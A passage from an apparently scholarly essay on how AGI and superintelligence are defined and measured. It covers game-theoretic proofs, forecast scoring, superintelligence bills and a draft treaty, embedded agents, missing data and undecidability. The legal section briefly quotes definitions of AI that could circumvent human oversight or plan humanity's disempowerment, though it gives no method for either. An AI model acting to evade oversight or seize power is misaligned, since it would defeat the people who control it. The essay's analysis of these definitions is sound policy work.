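The proof uses the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. In a version with ten moves, whoever stops at move *k* gets *k* + 1 points and the other player gets *k* − 1. If nobody stops, the first player gets 12 points and the second gets 10. The second player does better by stopping at move 10, so the first should stop at move 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so the first player should stop at move 1, taking 2 points and leaving the other with none. In experiments with long games of this kind, people overwhelmingly continue at their first turn and earn much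 more.

A machine that stops immediately is therefore below average. If it instead plans to stop at move 8, a human who has read its program stops at move 7 and gets 8 points while the machine gets 6. Either way, the machine is not superhuman by Ismail's definition.

Each assumption is necessary for the argument. Without access, the human has to guess the machine's strategy and may guess wrong. Without rationality, the human may know the strategy and still reply badly. If the machine can predict the human, each tries to outguess the other, and Ismail suggests that computing power might decide the outcome.

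The first and third assumptions give the human a large advantage, since a person whose plans were open to a rival would lose in the same way. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the player with the best reply earns more. That is true in this version of the game if the machine has a fixed plan that continues at its first turn, but Ismail's model also allows random choices. Suppose the machine continues until move 7 when it plays first, or move 8 when it plays second, then stops with probability 0.7 and otherwise continues to the end. The human's best reply is to continue past that point, which earns an average of 8 points a game over the two roles, but the machine averages 8.8. The human could beat the machine by stopping one move earlier, but would earn only 7.5 points, so a rational player would not do it. The theorem still illustrates how much the claim that a machine "outperforms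 humans in every game" depends on what each side knows about the other.

### Answers that no human can check

Any threshold above human ability also requires a way to score work that may be too hard for people to judge. This is easiest when a simple program can check the answer. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI-generated proof, written in the formal language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Software checks every step, so people don't have to follow the argument and need to confirm only that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

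Predictions can also be scored against actual events. Chojecki uses the squared difference between the probability an agent gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event occurs, a forecast of 90% has an error of 0.01 and a forecast of 50% has an error of 0.25. Over many events, the better forecaster has the lower average error, even if nobody understands its reasons. Games and other direct contests work in a similar way. However, a forecast about the next 30 years can't be scored until those years have passed.

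There is often no such check for legal arguments, policy advice and much of philosophy, so testers rely on expert opinion. A machine that is better than the experts may lose marks for disagreeing with them, as could happen in the test of research proposals described earlier. Ismail's requirement that experts approve of the machine's strategy has the same weakness. Definitions that cover "virtually all" domains include these subjects, so anyone claiming that a system meets such a definition would have to infer some of its abilities from its performance in other subjects.

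### Legal definitions

Legislators have begun to write thresholds of their own, and by September 2026 bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported. An earlier American bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, came from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", three characteristics:

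- It can operate autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments".
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

Testers could measure the first characteristic if it specified a length of time and a set of environments. The second doesn't specify which humans to compare the AI with or how to count domains. It also requires the AI only to match people, so it describes what researchers usually call AGI. The third combines "potentially" with "could plausibly", so no test result could clearly rule it out.

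This vagueness does limited harm in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because a developer's duties do not depend on the definition. They apply to the developer of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a number an inspector can estimate from computing records. A developer that refuses to take part in the government's evaluation programme would pay at least $1 million a day. The term "superintelligence" mainly affects what the programme must study and report to Congress.

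Under a ban on superintelligence, the definition determines who has broken the law. The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that either think at least as well as people do across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or are able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity". Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

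A broad range is less than most domains, so if "human" means a typical adult, competence in a few dozen fields might qualify. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong if the summary's first test is read this way, since *From AGI to ASI* describes current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to be AGI. If "human" means the best expert in each field, far fewer systems would qualify, if any. A court would have to choose between these readings. A published list of tasks, a comparison group and a pass mark would settle the matter in advance.

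The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines ASI solely by its danger, as any AI whose cognitive performance is far enough above human to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition doesn't require deciding in how many domains an AI must surpass humans. *Human ≠ AGI* points out that an AI could be dangerous through superiority in a few strategic domains. But whether a system meets the definition also depends on the world's defences, so better protection against engineered diseases could mean that an unchanged system no longer counts as ASI. Evaluators could also safely test only parts of the ability, such as planning or hacking in a simulation, and would have to infer the rest.

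The draft therefore relies on limits that inspectors can check. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Unauthorised training above these limits counts as an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer intended. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has the same definition and limits. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Their draft also requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At full speed, 16 of these chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

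The number of operations measures the computation used in training, though, and is a poor guide to ability unless training methods stay the same. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of at least three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues allow for this by letting the treaty's technical body change the limits. In urgent cases its director could change them immediately, and the change could last up to thirty days without approval from the council of member governments.

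## What the definitions assume and whether they agree

Most formal definitions assume that an agent is separate from its world, that its goal and the possible situations are given, that a tester can recognise intelligence, and that intelligence is a single quantity. Each assumption has its critics. The last is the easiest to test, by checking whether different definitions rank the same agents in the same order.

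### The agent outside its world

In the standard theory, the agent and its environment are two separate programs that exchange messages. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI is incomputable, so none of these environments contains AIXI or another agent like it. If two AIXIs play a game, each one's true environment includes the other, and neither gives that environment any weight. The usual guarantee that AIXI's predictions become accurate therefore doesn't apply, because it requires AIXI to give the true environment some weight, a condition called the "grain of truth".

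Adding the missing environment doesn't help. Suppose agent A uses a list of the strategies B might follow to work out its own best strategy, which is missing from B's list of A's strategies. If B adds it, B's beliefs change, and B's best strategy may become one that A has not listed. If A adds that one, A's best strategy may change too, and so on. The solution has to be a list that already contains the best strategies of agents who use it.

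Meulemans and colleagues construct such lists. Their agent considers "universes" instead of environments. A universe is a single program that produces the whole history, including the agent's actions, so the agent predicts both its actions and its observations. The programs may consult one of two kinds of hypothetical oracle, which have different drawbacks.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, which could lead to a paradox. A program could use the oracle to check whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so any fixed answer would be false. The oracle avoids this by answering at random with equal odds, which makes the probability exactly one half. With this oracle, agents may have different priors and can plan without limit. However, when a program never finishes, the oracle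 can assign the missing probability arbitrarily to the program's possible outputs.

The second kind of oracle answers questions only about the predictions of one mixture of universes. Like the original theory, it leaves out the probability of programs that never finish. But all agents must share one prior, and each may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. The agents can't plan infinitely far ahead, though their plans can become longer and more accurate over time.

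Including the agent in its world can change which action is best. Suppose two similar programs must each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will always defect, because defecting earns it 1 or 2 more points whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. If it thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *q*, its expected score is 3*q* for cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) for defecting, so it cooperates when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

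Philosophers dispute whether such evidence is a good reason to act. Meulemans and colleagues argue that ignoring it makes sense only for an agent that is separate from the world it models. They also show that the universal prior supports this kind of reasoning. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, whereas describing one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The prior therefore gives much more weight to worlds where agents resemble each other. Universal intelligence, by contrast, gives an environment the same weight regardless of which agent is in it.

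Even with embedding, dogmatic beliefs can lock every agent into a poor policy. Embedding can make the problem worse, because an agent may come to treat any departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Agents in this framework may therefore earn little reward even though they learn to predict one another accurately.

### Who supplies the goal and the possibilities

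The reward rule sets the goal in Legg and Hutter's measure, and the designers set it in ARC-AGI-3, so an agent cannot raise its score on either by choosing a better goal. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) accept this separation of intelligence from goals, since decision theory also takes preferences as given, even those that observers find unethical. They argue that intelligence lies mainly in working out which states of the world are possible.

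Their main example is missing data. Suppose that an old drug cures 50% of patients. In a trial of a new one, 30% of the patients drop out and 60% of the rest recover. The new drug's true recovery rate depends on what happened to the dropouts:

| Assumption about the dropouts | Possible recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 72% |
| Their rate is within 20 points of the others' | 54% to 66% |
| Their rate is the same as the others' | 60% |

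Under either of the last two assumptions, the new drug is better in every possible case. With no assumption, the choice depends on the decision rule. A rule that makes the worst case as good as possible favours the old drug, because its 50% is better than the new drug's worst case of 42%. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret favours the new drug, which might be 8 points worse than the old one or as much as 22 points better. A larger trial with the same dropout rate would not narrow the range.

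Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence is a general ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, one that is neither falsely certain nor so broad that it ignores credible information. They don't count computing power as intelligence, since a calculator is not more intelligent than its user. For example, recent American election polls often have response rates below 2%, so without assumptions about nonrespondents, a candidate's support could lie anywhere in a range of more than 98 percentage points. The arithmetic is easy, but judging which assumptions are credible is hard.

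They also object to Legg and Hutter's weights, because they know of no good reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Legg and Hutter's measure can be defended against this objection, since its weights specify what a test should reward. The objection is more serious for AIXI, which uses simplicity to estimate which environment it is in.

The universal prior gives weight to every computable environment, so nobody has to specify the possibilities. In the drug trial, these include every computable pattern of dropout and recovery. This largely addresses the worry about leaving something out, although the prior still omits worlds that contain AIXI itself.

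It does not answer the worry about credibility. As with the dogmatic prior, evidence cannot separate hypotheses that agree about everything the agent observes. Suppose the program for "dropouts recover as often as the others" is 10 bits shorter than the one for "dropouts rarely recover". AIXI then favours the first by 1,024 to 1, and data from a million more patients with the same gaps would leave those odds unchanged. AIXI might look for the dropouts' hospital records, which would help, but no record can show how a patient would have fared on the other drug. A real machine also can't consider every computable world, so it needs the ability that Dominitz and Manski describe.

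Dominitz and Manski admit that "realistic" and "credible" are vague. A tester could still measure part of this ability by deleting known outcomes from old trials and asking people and machines for a range. The best ranges would be narrow and still contain the true figure. The results would also help assess their doubt that current machine-learning designs will lead to machines that handle missing data better than people do.

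### Whether a tester can recognise intelligence

Some definitions make intelligence depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs count as intelligent under such a definition and others don't, then by Rice's theorem (1953) no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

A standard proof that no method can tell whether an arbitrary program is intelligent starts by assuming that one exists. Given a program A that the method classes as intelligent and any other program P, we can write a third program that runs P, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like A. If P eventually stops, the new program is as intelligent as A. If P never stops, the new program never does anything, so it is presumably not intelligent. The method could therefore tell whether any program P stops, which is known to be impossible.

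Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from Rice's theorem in 2021 that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is intelligent. Fox considers this a mistake, because speed is plausibly part of intelligence. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good its answers were. The proof builds a new program that runs some program P and then behaves like an intelligent program A, so that the new program is intelligent only if P stops. This fails if intelligence requires a time limit, because P might run for a billion years before stopping, and the new program would then be unintelligent. Fox also proves that some traits that depend on more than behaviour are undecidable, so rejecting the argument from Rice's theorem does not show that intelligence is decidable. Whether it is decidable remains open until someone defines intelligence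 more exactly.

Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether a program's universal intelligence is above 0.5, provided some programs pass and others fail, because the answer depends only on the program's behaviour. The same is true of asymptotic optimality. The theorem does not apply directly to Chollet's formula, which also depends on what the learner contains. If two learners behave identically but one has an unused copy of the solution in its memory, the formula gives that one higher priors. The formula is incomputable anyway.

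Undecidability also does not prevent a correct verdict on a particular machine because, as Fox stresses, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. For example, one can prove that a program that always rests will never learn to climb the playground slide. If a definition lists finitely many tasks and sets a time limit for each, a tester can run the program and stop it when time is up. The remaining difficulty is the ordinary one that success on the listed tasks does not guarantee success on others.

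### One quantity or several

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, replacement of human labour, a place in a scheme of levels, a profile of human abilities, or efficiency in learning new skills. A sixth position rejects the question of whether a system is AGI.

To test whether the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones applies each definition to the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels, ability profile or learning efficiency, and the economic definitions could not be applied without data on how much labour AI had replaced. Scores on the ARC-AGI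 tests have since risen close to the maximum, so some of these results might now change. Even if the claim held under every definition, the definitions would still measure different things. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and made the judgements alone, and acknowledges that others need to repeat the exercise.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues instead that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing whether it compares people or AIs. Chen judges candidate definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. The candidates are IQ, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen prefers prediction but finds that it does not explain how predictions lead to benefits, and so defines intelligence as the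 ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

A system can be good at prediction but poor at benefiting from it. Suppose one system scores 90% for prediction and 30% for benefiting from it, while another scores 60% and 50%. The first has the higher average, 60% against 55%, but the second has the higher product, 30% against 27%. A definition that includes both abilities therefore needs a rule for combining them, and different rules can rank the same systems differently.

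Carnap concluded that people used the word "probability" for two concepts, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and he found no broader concept that covered both. As Chen recounts, many disputes came from scholars who criticised each other's definitions without noticing that they were defining different things. "Intelligence" may also refer to more than one concept, so there may be no single right definition. An employer may want to know how well a system works now, while someone planning for unfamiliar problems may care more about how fast it learns, and a single number could mislead both.

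Keeping several measures lets a company choose whichever one its product passes. Choosing the measure before the test would prevent this. Aguilera Briones also proposes recording who wrote a definition, who profits from its result, who certifies that result and who may change the threshold. A definition written by a company with a stake in the result may still be sound, but it is less suitable as a public standard.

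### Three imagined agents

The choice of definition matters because the main definitions can rank the same agents differently. An invented example with 100 tasks, one of which is chess, shows how far they can disagree. Each attempt at a task receives a score between 0 and 1, and acting at random scores 0.1.

- **The memoriser** has a table of perfect chess moves. It earns 1 at chess from the first attempt and 0.1 at everything else, and it never learns.
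- **The searcher** tries possible strategies in a fixed order. It earns 0.1 on its first 10,000 attempts at any task and 1 on every attempt after that.
- **The quick learner** earns 0.1 on its first 10 attempts at any task and 0.6 from then on.

For universal intelligence, suppose all tasks have equal weight and each one's rewards shrink by 1% per attempt. For skill-acquisition efficiency, suppose the required skill is 0.6. Like the beginner in the earlier example, both learners start with 20 bits of a 100-bit solution and have a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. For the human threshold, suppose experts earn 0.8 at every task and the test comes after 1,000 attempts.

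| Measure | Memoriser | Searcher | Quick learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.552 |
| Asymptotic optimality (average gap in the limit) | Fails (0.89) | Passes (0) | Fails (0.40) |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
| Tasks at which it beats experts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent comes first on at least one measure, although all four rankings rest on the same facts.

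The quick learner has the highest universal intelligence because rewards shrink to almost nothing long before the searcher becomes competent. If they shrank by only one part in a million per attempt, the searcher would score 0.99 and the quick learner 0.60. Even with the original discount, the memoriser would rank first if chess had slightly more than half the total weight.

The searcher would be asymptotically optimal even if it needed ten billion attempts. This assumes that it can eventually master every task in the class, which no deterministic computable agent could do if the class included all computable environments. Asymptotic optimality also doesn't measure partial success, so the quick learner and the memoriser both fail, although one is much closer to the best possible performance.

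The memoriser scores zero for skill-acquisition efficiency because it had its chess skill from the start and learns no other skill. The searcher's low score assumes that each attempt gives it useful information and that it needs to see everything 1,000 times as often as the quick learner. If its extra attempts contained nothing useful, Chollet's formula would not count them as experience, and the two would tie at 0.24. Raising the required skill from 0.6 to 1 would reverse the order, because the quick learner would never reach it and would score zero, while the searcher would score 0.0005.

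None of the three is superintelligent after 1,000 attempts, since the memoriser beats experts only at chess. After 10,000 attempts, the searcher beats them at all 100 tasks. The result also depends on whether the systems are compared with experts or with typical people. If a typical person earns 0.5, the quick learner is above human level at every task after 1,000 attempts and might count as an AGI, even though it never beats an expert at any task.

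These figures also leave out computing time. If each attempt took the searcher a year of calculation, its universal intelligence, optimality gap and skill-acquisition efficiency would stay the same. But it would need 10,000 years to become good at even one task, which is far too slow for the ASI threshold in *From AGI to ASI*.
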